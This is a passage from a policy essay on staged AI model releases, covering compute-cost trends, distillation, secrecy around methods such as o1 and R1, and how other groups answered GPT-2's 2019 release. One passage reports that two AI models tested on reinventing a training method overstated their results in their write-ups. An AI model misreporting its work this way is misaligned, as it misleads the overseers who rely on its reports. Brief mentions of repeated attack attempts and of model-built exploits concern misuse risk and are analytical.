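The estimates vary so much partly because of how analysts make them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one common method. The analyst picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and fits a line through them if there are at least three. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. With so few points, a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that this implies a 5¹²-fold improvement a year, or about 244 million-fold.

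The rate may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports small experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a very small training run and 26 times less in one 30 times larger. The paper attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. This conclusion relies on extrapolating from small runs to ones about 100,000 times larger. If the conclusion is right, g is not constant. An expensive capability would become cheaper quickly at first and then more slowly as its cost approached what small organisations can pay, so the poorest actors would wait longer than the formula implies.

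However, the window depends on the budget of the best-funded developer willing to release its weights, since poorer actors can use those weights once they are published. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that publish weights, together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For a tenfold gap, the formula gives a wait of 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10.

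The actual delay has been shorter. The best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity that October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. There would have been no lag if the leading developers had published their weights at release, so these figures roughly measure the time developers gain by withholding them.

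Even those figures are averages, and one release can make them outdated. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Not all of those tests measured hacking ability, so Amodei may still have been right, but a developer planning a six-month stage could not have counted on rivals taking that long to catch up.

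### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is likely one reason for the short lag, since it lets a developer with less compute get some of the benefit of a rival's expensive training run without paying for it.

Epoch AI reviewed the evidence, which it considers patchy, and concluded that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but less than tenfold. Distillation doesn't require an enormous amount of text. Developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

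If distillation cuts the compute needed to match the model by a factor of five, a tenfold gap becomes twofold, and the wait falls to about eight months at g = 3 and under four months at g = 10. These figures are close to the observed lags, but the agreement is loose because five is only one reading of "several" and some estimates of g already include distillation. Analysts usually count the compute used to train the smaller model but not the compute used to train its teacher.

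Distillation loses more performance as the student model gets smaller. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. A model probably still needs a lot of trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task, and that training takes additional compute.

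Distillation weakens the second premise, because a rival can train on an existing model's answers instead of repeating the whole training process. This makes opening an API riskier, even though the model's weights stay private. A developer can slow distillation by limiting its strongest model to selected customers, since rivals without access can't collect its answers. GPT-2's staged release protected the full model in a similar way. People who downloaded the smaller versions could generate as much text as they liked, but none of it came from a better model than the one they already had.

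### Capability bought at the time of use

The four premises concern training compute. Models also do better when they use more compute at run time, and producing the best results on some tests now costs thousands of dollars, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

The developer of a hosted model can use its cap on compute per request as a second series of stages, raising the cap as it learns more and lowering it if something goes wrong. It can also run the model itself with a hundred times the compute its customers get, to see what customers could do at a later stage. A developer that stages by model size can run this kind of test only after paying to train the larger model.

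Users can partly get around such limits by splitting a job across many requests or several accounts. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and the attacker can easily tell when it has worked, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. A limit on each request does little to prevent this unless the developer also tracks total use.

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer limit the model's use. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. That is a small fraction of what the model cost to train. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. With chips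 also improving by 1.3 times a year, the same attack would cost about $66 after two years.

The cost of the machines needed to run large models used to give those models some protection. Leahy told Shevlane that even someone who had GPT-3's weights would need hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to run it. That protection does not last long either. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before.

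A developer deciding whether to publish a small version first therefore has to test it with as much computation as a determined attacker could buy, now or in later years, since people will still have the file. A small model that fails a dangerous task in one cheap attempt may succeed when someone spends $1,000 on it. Withholding the larger model would then protect nobody from that danger.

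## Why algorithmic ideas are hard to release in stages

An algorithmic innovation is a new method that yields a new capability or the same capability for less compute. It is hard to release in stages because once a rival understands the method, the inventor has little left to withhold. A trained model is much better protected when training is expensive, because a rival who knows how to build it must still pay for the computation.

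Researchers also tend to publish their methods promptly. In the typical project Shevlane describes, they train a model using familiar techniques with some change, compare it with similar models on standard tests, and write up the change in a conference paper of about eight pages. They can expect later users to cite them but have no right to stop anyone from using the idea. Few apply for a patent, which would give them some control.

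The 2018 report on malicious use noted how quickly researchers reproduced new algorithms. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues applied this point to the staged release of GPT-2. They argued that obscurity was no longer "a valid release strategy going forward" because OpenAI had already described the model and published smaller versions, so motivated people could replicate the results whatever OpenAI withheld. This may be the earliest statement of this limit on staged release, though it concerned a single model and did not separate the method from the weights.

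### How an idea differs from a model

OpenAI could release GPT-2 in four sizes because it had trained four models, but it could not divide the training method in the same way. Anyone who understood how OpenAI had trained the smallest model also understood, in outline, how to train the largest. A developer can demonstrate a method on a small model, but readers with more compute can scale it up. The demonstration may even make the method look harmless, since many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A developer could publish the less powerful parts of some methods first, but not every method has separable parts.

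Copying a method usually takes far fewer resources than discovering it, because the discoverer also has to run the experiments that fail. The team that made OpenGPT-2 trained ten models when, in hindsight, one would have been enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that confirming a method at scale may often take much more compute than its inventors first used. A paper that reports large-scale results therefore spares its readers an expensive experiment. They still have to adapt the method to their own machines, and a few wrong settings can ruin a training run, as the German student's version of GPT-2 suggests.

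Nobody can withdraw an idea once it is published. Published weights are nearly as hard to withdraw, but a developer that releases a small model can still withhold the larger one. A developer that publishes a method usually has no later release to cancel if the method proves dangerous.

News of success can help rivals even if the developer explains nothing, as Howard pointed out about GPT-2. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally promising approaches and only one works. If it tries them in random order, it will need 5.5 attempts on average. If a competitor's product rules out all but two, the average falls to 1.5.

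The last difference affects other developers' releases. A published model gives everyone that model, while a published method makes everyone's compute go further, including on models that nobody has trained yet. In the earlier formula for how long an actor must wait to afford a model, g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. A new method that cuts the required compute by a further factor k shortens that wait by

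ln(k) / ln(g) years,

whatever the model costs. If g is 3, a threefold saving brings the date forward by a year, and a saving of only 1.7 times is enough to use up a six-month window. If g is 10, it takes a saving of 3.2 times to do the same. A company that publishes a method can thus ruin the timetable of a competitor that is carefully staging a quite different model.

### What developers published after GPT-2

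OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model for nine months, but it described the method and published the model's code on the first day. The German student estimated that this code was about 80% of what he needed. That is only one person's impression, but OpenAI did withhold very little of the idea.

NVIDIA went further with Megatron, a larger language model from the same year. It published the training code but withheld the weights. This made commercial sense because NVIDIA sells the chips people use to train such models.

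The pattern continued with models comparable to GPT-3. An analyst who studied nine of them found that their developers almost always disclosed the method and the main settings, even though five had not published the training code and only one had released its full dataset. Companies had reason to be open about methods, since details made their results more believable and good researchers wanted to work where they could publish.

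The analyst estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's settings would save someone replicating it about 8% of the compute (90% interval 1% to 20%), or $440,000. EleutherAI borrowed those settings because it could not afford to search for its own. Having the training code as well might have saved the group two months, but would have saved Meta only about two weeks because Meta had more experienced engineers.

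These are rough guesses, and they leave out the GPT-3 paper's most valuable finding, that GPT-2's design kept performing better as it was scaled up to a hundred times the size. Withholding the settings would have slowed replication slightly, but OpenAI could not have withheld that finding without hiding the model.

OpenAI later became much more secretive about its methods. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's design, training method, data or compute, and cited competition and safety as reasons. The next major advance therefore tested how long a method could stay private when its inventor tried to protect it.

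### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in that year's AIME mathematics competition on a single attempt, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

OpenAI explained the general approach behind o1. It had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. OpenAI also revealed that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. It withheld the weights, data, training code and details of the algorithm. It showed a few full examples of the model's reasoning but hid the rest from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. This made distillation harder, because rivals could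 collect o1's answers but not the reasoning behind them.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it published the weights of R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME. In the accompanying paper, DeepSeek gave much more information than OpenAI had in its announcement, describing the learning algorithm, the rules for rewarding correct answers, the order of the training stages and some failed approaches. It did not publish the training data or the full training code.

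Within days of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the central effect of its training method on a number puzzle, using a small model and less than $30 of compute. Their model was far less capable than R1, but this was enough to start experimenting with the method.

DeepSeek was already working on mathematical reasoning before o1-preview came out, so the 130 days aren't a measure of how long it needed to copy o1. It had published the algorithm it used, Group Relative Policy Optimization, seven months earlier, in February 2024, and might have built R1 anyway. Its paper credits o1 with first showing that longer reasoning improves results, so the announcement probably encouraged the project, but an outsider can't tell how many months it saved. OpenAI kept the details to itself, controlled access to the model, and released o1 in steps, with the full version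 following the preview in December. The case shows that even with these measures, OpenAI had only about four months before an equivalent model and a working method were both public.

Four months might have been long enough to study o1 before a wider release, but it was much too short to prepare the world for reasoning models in general.

The method may nevertheless have taken longer to reach some developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The pace of improvement at the frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but the acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not similarly double until late 2025, although it had released a reasoning model that February. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations came from large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic began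 later. If so, even a rich and expert company needed about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of an idea it already knew.

The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to help from coding agents. The benefits of reasoning models also varied with the task. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by Epoch AI, found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a coding test that gives a model no tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Even if an idea is easy to copy, learning to use it well at scale may be difficult.

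### Ways to hold a method back

Whittlestone and Ovadya argue in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) that researchers can choose what to release, when, and to whom, rather than treating publication as all or nothing. Researchers already make such choices for practical and commercial reasons, and many papers are published without the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication.

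The simplest option is to keep the method secret and release only the models it produces, staging them through an API in the usual way. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a theoretical study of how cheaper models catch up with leading ones, assumes that efficiency gains reach every developer. It acknowledges that this is a simplification and that secret methods could slow the catching up substantially.

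Leading companies now take such secrecy seriously. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove confidential information from the published account. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid revealing anything that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Keeping a method from rivals also keeps outside critics from examining it, and employees who know it can still leave for another company.

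Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that less openness could concentrate power in a few wealthy groups. They suggest that established procedures and institutions should govern decisions to withhold research, so that a company can't cite the risk of misuse whenever it wants to keep an advance to itself. That would help with legitimacy, but the reviewers would also need access to the withheld research.

A developer can also publish part of a method, and has many options between disclosing nothing and disclosing everything. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, separately scores whether a developer describes all the stages of training, whether it explains the objective of each, and whether it releases code that outsiders could use to train and run the model. That code need not match what the company uses internally. But leaving out the settings protects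 a method only if they are hard to find, and the estimate for GPT-3 suggests that a competent rival can find them for a modest fraction of the training cost.

Publishing an idea late gives developers of defences time to prepare, much as a fixed delay before publishing weights does. They can use that time only if they know what will be published.

Computer security researchers customarily warn those affected by a flaw before publishing it, and AI researchers could follow the same practice. Whittlestone and Ovadya think delaying or coordinating the release of AI research could make a substantial difference where it allows time to build defences. I expect this to work best for narrow methods, such as a new way to defeat a particular safety filter, because the filter's owner can repair it. A way to train any model with a tenth of the compute leaves no such flaw to repair, and nearly everyone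 would need to prepare for it, so warning them all would amount to publishing it.

Some decisions would therefore have to come before the research is done. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that reviewers could assess risks at the start of a project, as ethics boards do in medicine, and discourage or monitor dangerous lines of work. They admit that this is hard in AI because researchers often develop general abilities that people can use for many purposes.

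### Could rivals reinvent a secret method?

Keeping a method secret achieves little if others soon find it independently. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a relevant experiment by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two AI models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of processing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

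Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous assessment, but its technique slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that came from rerunning near-identical experiments until one happened to score well. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. In their write-ups, both models made their results look better than they were.

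*ResearchGym* (2026), an earlier test with a similar design, gave agents the data, scoring programs and baselines from five published projects but withheld each paper's method. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the baseline in only one of 15 evaluations.

This is limited evidence that rivals may not quickly reinvent a secret method. Epoch AI tested one technique and two models working alone, whereas a rival company would also have human researchers. The models also had no hint of what kind of technique to look for, while o1's competitors knew to try reinforcement learning on written reasoning.

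Newer models that had apparently memorised details of SDPO did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Secrecy therefore only partly explains why models fail to match a method they don't know. Owen and Bye also note that recent models do far better on the task than models of a year earlier would have done, so any protection from models' inability to reproduce a method may be brief.

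### How much of the progress in 2026 came from methods

If developers are finding better methods faster, windows could shrink even for models that are very expensive to train. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that seem to support this possibility. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have completed only pretraining, the long first phase in which models learn to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures show competitors where the company stands.

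Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of the record for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

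Larger training runs and better data also lower log-perplexity, so the acceleration in the score does not mean that OpenAI discovered methods seven times as fast. OpenAI plotted its models by date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the x-axis. Without that information, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of methods from the effect of spending.

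The timing may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then trained a series of larger models. gw presents this as the default explanation rather than as established fact. If it is right, methods did contribute, but many of them were older than the jump in the chart, and the steep part of the curve may not last.

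The measure has faults. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, taken from its own code. A METR employee quoted in the same post thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research and development, though this is an informed personal opinion and not a measurement.

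Log-perplexity also misses gains from reasoning and other training after pretraining, which account for most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two models had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The curve is therefore flat during a period of rapid progress in methods, which makes the contrast with 2026 look sharper than it should.

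*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the causes, but it covers earlier years and much smaller models. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, the two gains made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times per year.

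Patel and Han caution against concluding that model research hardly mattered. They argue that its main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible, which their small experiments could not measure. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models.

A company can withhold a finished dataset, just as it can withhold model weights, and a rival must then spend time and money building another. But the technique for choosing good web pages for the dataset spreads as other ideas do.

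Methods almost certainly account for part of OpenAI's faster progress in 2026, but the published evidence is not enough to estimate their share. The share matters for staging. Suppose the year's gains were worth a tenfold increase in compute. If they came from spending ten times as much on compute, a rival whose budget stayed the same would need an extra 2.1 years to catch up when g is 3, or one year when g is 10. If they came from a published method, the rival would get them too and would need no extra time. If the method were secret, the rival would face the longer wait, but only until somebody leaked or reinvented the method. A developer relying on a secret method would therefore be unwise to plan its stages around the longer wait.

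Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. AI systems capable of making those advances would probably also be much better than Sol and Fable 5 at rediscovering ideas that another company had kept secret.

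## How other groups responded to GPT-2

OpenAI had described GPT-2's method on the first day, so other capable groups could try to build the full model themselves. OpenAI could keep it from the public only as long as every one of those groups failed or chose not to publish. Shevlane calls the rest of 2019 a test of whether AI researchers could coordinate on a delay. None of them had agreed to delay, and OpenAI had no authority over anyone outside the company.

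Shevlane thinks the field was badly suited to the task. In 2020, a leading machine-learning conference accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. More than half came from universities alone, which have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Researchers build their careers on papers, and even the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous gave them something new to write about. Many researchers also thought a delay was futile. A professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough compute could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two.

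By September, at least six groups outside OpenAI had trained a model of roughly GPT-2's full size or larger.

| Date in 2019 | Group | Parameters | Weights of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | 1.5 billion | Given to researchers on request; public from September |
| June | Connor Leahy, Technical University of Munich | 1.5 billion | Withheld |
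| June | Facebook and Harvard University | 1.4 billion | Withheld |
| August | NVIDIA (Megatron) | 8.3 billion | Withheld, but training code public |
| August | Brown University (OpenGPT-2) | 1.5 billion | Public |
| September | Salesforce (CTRL) | 1.63 billion | Public |

### Grover

Zellers's team built Grover in about two months, specifically to write fake news. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles, along with their headlines, dates, authors and web domains, so a user could supply a false headline and the name of a newspaper and get a matching article. GPT-2, by contrast, was hard to steer. When people rated how trustworthy articles seemed, propaganda by human writers scored 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42 (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*).

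The team published the smaller Grover models and withheld the largest. Zellers told Shevlane that the largest model was nothing to worry about, because Grover was also good at detecting its own text. But some other language researchers thought such models were dangerous, and Zellers did not want to "rub people the wrong way" by posting the largest model immediately.

The team was less strict about other things. It published its full training code, which OpenAI had not done. Researchers could get the largest model by emailing Zellers, who searched for their names online and thought a university address might help. An impostor could probably have passed that check. The team also published its largest detector, which it had built from a copy of the generator saved seven-eighths of the way through training. Shevlane raises the possibility that an attacker could have turned the detector back into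 a generator.

It is also unclear whether Grover's small models were as safe to publish as GPT-2's. The two families came in matching sizes, but Grover was more reliable at writing believable fake news, one of OpenAI's main fears. GPT-2's broader training, however, might make it easier to misuse in other ways. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how to compare the potential for misuse of models with different strengths. Two developers can therefore follow the same release schedule, measured in parameters, and still create very different levels of risk.

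### A student's copy

On 6 June, Connor Leahy, a German student, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on it. He had already published a smaller copy with slightly more parameters than any GPT-2 model OpenAI had released by then.

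OpenAI's secrecy had helped to attract Leahy. He distrusted authority, thought of himself as a "curious hacker" and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth" and that it was "much cooler to do something scary".

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he made the announcement. By the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, and a couple of the researchers who had worked on GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, referring to Russia's social media campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously after the call but still leaned towards publishing.

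The Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher then persuaded Leahy by arguing that the staged release could help make caution normal, even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless. Leahy did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break such a norm, and on 13 June he announced he would keep the model private.

By then Leahy also knew that his copy was poor. OpenAI had helped him evaluate it, and he published the results in *Addendum* (2019). On the LAMBADA test, his model's perplexity was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He admitted that he had made beginner's mistakes in his first tests, such as letting training data mix with test data. He doubted that his model's writing was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2's.

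Leahy therefore gave up little by withholding his model. He still thought that someone could save a lot of compute by building a better model from it, and that publishing it would undermine his message about caution. The case is decent evidence that a developer can win over a stranger by taking him seriously. But OpenAI had the chance to persuade him only because he announced his plan more than three weeks ahead and asked for objections.

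### The groups that published

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two Brown students, published OpenGPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its third model. According to Shevlane, OpenGPT-2 was generally slightly worse at predicting text than the full GPT-2 but better than OpenAI's third model. For the first time, anyone could download a rough equivalent of the version OpenAI was withholding.

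The students presented their release as a test of OpenAI's strategy. They argued that if two people with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, an attacker could too, and would then have the largest model before the public did. Gokaslan and colleagues also shared Zellers's view that defenders needed large models to detect generated text.

Their success was good evidence that attackers could copy GPT-2, but it did not show that any had. Publishing the weights also helped people who lacked the skill, patience or hardware to make a copy. A delay was most likely to affect these people, and OpenAI had never claimed that it could stop a well-funded government.

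Salesforce, a business software company, published CTRL in September. Its researchers trained the model to associate text with labels called control codes. A user could request a product review with a particular star rating, or text in the style of a particular internet forum. Web addresses also worked as labels. When the researchers changed the year in an invented CNN web address for a story about a meeting between the American president and the British prime minister, the model wrote about a different president. Some critics had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda, but CTRL was much easier to control.

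*CTRL* (2019) defended the release of its model at length. The researchers wanted other scientists to be able to check their results, and they thought history showed that voluntary bans by scientists were inadequate for governing technologies with so many uses. Instead, they tried to imagine future misuses, asked outside experts to review the release, and attached a code of conduct that they acknowledged had no legal force. They also invited users to email them about how they were using the model, although this was unlikely to reveal malicious uses such as spam.

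The outside experts came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. OpenAI was also working with the Partnership, and in March the two had hosted a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests did not agree. Solaiman and colleagues later cited the release of CTRL as an early trial of processes based on the Partnership's project on publication norms. Salesforce had followed a process that OpenAI helped to develop, yet it published a model slightly larger than the one OpenAI was withholding.

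The Grover team published its largest model in September as well, seeing "little harm" in doing so because several similar models were already public. OpenAI used much the same reasoning in November. Each release made the next one easier to justify, so restraint that depended on other groups also holding back was fragile.

### The groups that held back

Some companies deferred to OpenAI out of courtesy. Hugging Face, which was then developing a conversational AI product, announced in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair, since the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's schedule out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard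 about these issues".

OpenAI did not have to convince either company that GPT-2 was dangerous, which made it easier to get their cooperation. But the wait was short, so this courtesy was easy to extend. The companies might not have waited several years, or held back a model their revenue depended on.

NVIDIA withheld the weights of its Megatron model for a different reason. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. But Gokaslan thought a high-school student with enough money could train a model like GPT-2 using Megatron's published training code. Withholding the weights therefore affected only people who could not get the chips needed for training.

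The Facebook and Harvard researchers had trained their model for a paper on detecting machine-written text and did not publish its weights either. Large companies remained cautious after OpenAI's final GPT-2 release. In January 2020 Google researchers described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but kept the weights private, citing safety and bias challenges. Microsoft soon announced a language model with 17 billion parameters and also withheld its weights. Some of the restraint was only symbolic. When Microsoft released a chatbot model, it left out a small piece of code needed to produce replies, but one of the researchers linked to substitutes that other people had written.

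Cameron, an OpenAI employee, believed that OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" by talking about risks so loudly, and that other developers now feared bad coverage. This is plausible, but Cameron had some reason to overestimate OpenAI's influence, and is also Shevlane's source for the motives of NVIDIA and, for its largest model, Microsoft. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind the projects at Google, Microsoft and Facebook, who had made their decisions quietly.

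Companies could also enforce restraint more easily than universities. Their managers review papers before publication and can block them. Companies also employ lawyers, public relations staff and policy specialists whose jobs include considering the risks of publication, some of whom talk to their counterparts elsewhere. Cameron, for example, was in touch with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A doctoral student in Europe told Shevlane that a company paying someone $200,000 a year could tell them to follow its norms, while academics worked for many institutions in many countries.

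Managers can use the same power to suppress criticism. In 2020, Google's reviewers asked one of its researchers, Timnit Gebru, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected censorship, and Gebru left the company.

The events of 2019 only loosely fit this distinction between companies and research institutions. Salesforce had the means to hold back CTRL but published it, while the Grover team, based at a university and a non-profit institute, delayed its release. A company's structure helps its managers enforce a decision, but they may still decide to publish.

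### Google's free compute

Leahy and the Brown students got their free compute from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that lent researchers the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. The Grover and CTRL teams also used TPUs and thanked the same manager for help.

The first chips Leahy received had too little memory, and he had "basically given up" when Google's staff asked him for feedback on them. They also asked whether he was working on any papers or blog posts. He replied that he had been trying to make GPT-2 but would need a full pod, a large cluster of TPUs. They offered him one, and he wrote afterwards that they had not asked for a formal application or qualifications.

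The Brown students applied through the programme's website without success, then found someone at their university who knew the programme's head. According to Gokaslan, Google's staff were happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention and they did not want the press to report that Google was giving out "dangerous compute".

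Gokaslan thought Google had a commercial motive. Programmers have to tailor the code for a large training run to a particular kind of chip. If researchers published GPT-2-like models that ran on TPUs, a company that wanted to build on their work would find it easiest to rent TPUs from Google. For a while, such models were also much easier to train on TPUs than on NVIDIA's chips, and GPT-2 was "really good marketing". NVIDIA then published Megatron's code, which made large models easier to train on its own chips. Both companies gained when more people trained large models, regardless of OpenAI's release schedule.

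The people who lent the chips and the researchers who withheld the chatbot a few months later worked for the same company. A promise from a company's research lab may therefore mean little if the company's cloud business has the opposite incentive.

Donated compute also weakens the protection that a high training cost provides. The cost keeps a model exclusive only if neither a would-be copier nor any potential sponsor can afford it, and in 2019 Google was offering to sponsor. Google's staff could have asked borrowers to delay publishing their weights as a condition of using the chips, which could have slowed replication, but they asked the Brown students only to keep quiet.

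### How long the window lasted

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because of the four-to-seven-month delay mentioned earlier. Four months roughly fits Grover, which an impostor might have obtained by email from late May, and seven months fits CTRL. OpenGPT-2, the first rough equivalent that anyone could download, came out 189 days (just over six months) after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI withheld its own model for another 75 days, although by then withholding it protected very little.

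Other groups' restraint accounts for part of those six months. If the Grover team had published its largest model along with its paper, the window would have closed after about three and a half months. Cooperation therefore added nearly three months at most, unless Hugging Face or another company had a comparable model earlier. The rest was the time others needed to build a comparable model. Withholding GPT-2 may also have shortened the window, since Leahy and the Brown students set out to copy the model because it was off limits.

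GPT-2 was a fairly easy test of whether other groups would wait to publish. Those that waited lost little, and OpenAI had found no actual misuse of GPT-2 by the time it released the full model. Looking back in 2024, Clark compared the situation to financial trading, where people may be right about what will happen but are unlikely to get the timing right (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Developers who believed that a model could do serious damage might take more care, but they might also gain much more by publishing first.

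Before the first release, OpenAI did not know whether other labs would publish similar models, or how soon. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news summary from August, reported that OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, some of which were staging their own releases. Yet Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that OpenAI had been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". They put this down to researchers' habit of keeping results private until they publish a paper, and recommended better communication between organisations.

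OpenAI missed at least one chance to learn more when GPT-2's developers did not reply to several emails from the Brown students asking for technical advice. Neither the students nor the Salesforce researchers contacted OpenAI's policy team before publishing, and the Grover team did not consult OpenAI before its first release.

A developer needs this information to decide how long to wait. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, each group with an equivalent model has a 20% chance of publishing during the next stage, independently of the others. With one such group, the developer should wait for the 70% test. With five, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the developer would do slightly better to release at once. A developer that had heard of only one of the five could easily make the wrong choice. The real groups did not act independently, so one publication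 could sharply raise the chance of another.

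## Coordination among developers with unequal compute

A staged release lasts only while every developer able to match the withheld system keeps its own version private. In 2019 two students ended GPT-2's staged release early by publishing their own version, although several better-funded groups were still holding back. The length of a staged release therefore depends on the developer least willing to wait, and compute largely determines which developers are able to end it.

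### One publication is enough

Suppose n developers can match a system, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing the weights of its matching system during a stage. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one developer, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. With five developers, the chance rises to 79% over three such stages. With twenty developers, keeping the overall chance at 10% for a single stage would require each developer's chance to be only about 0.5%.

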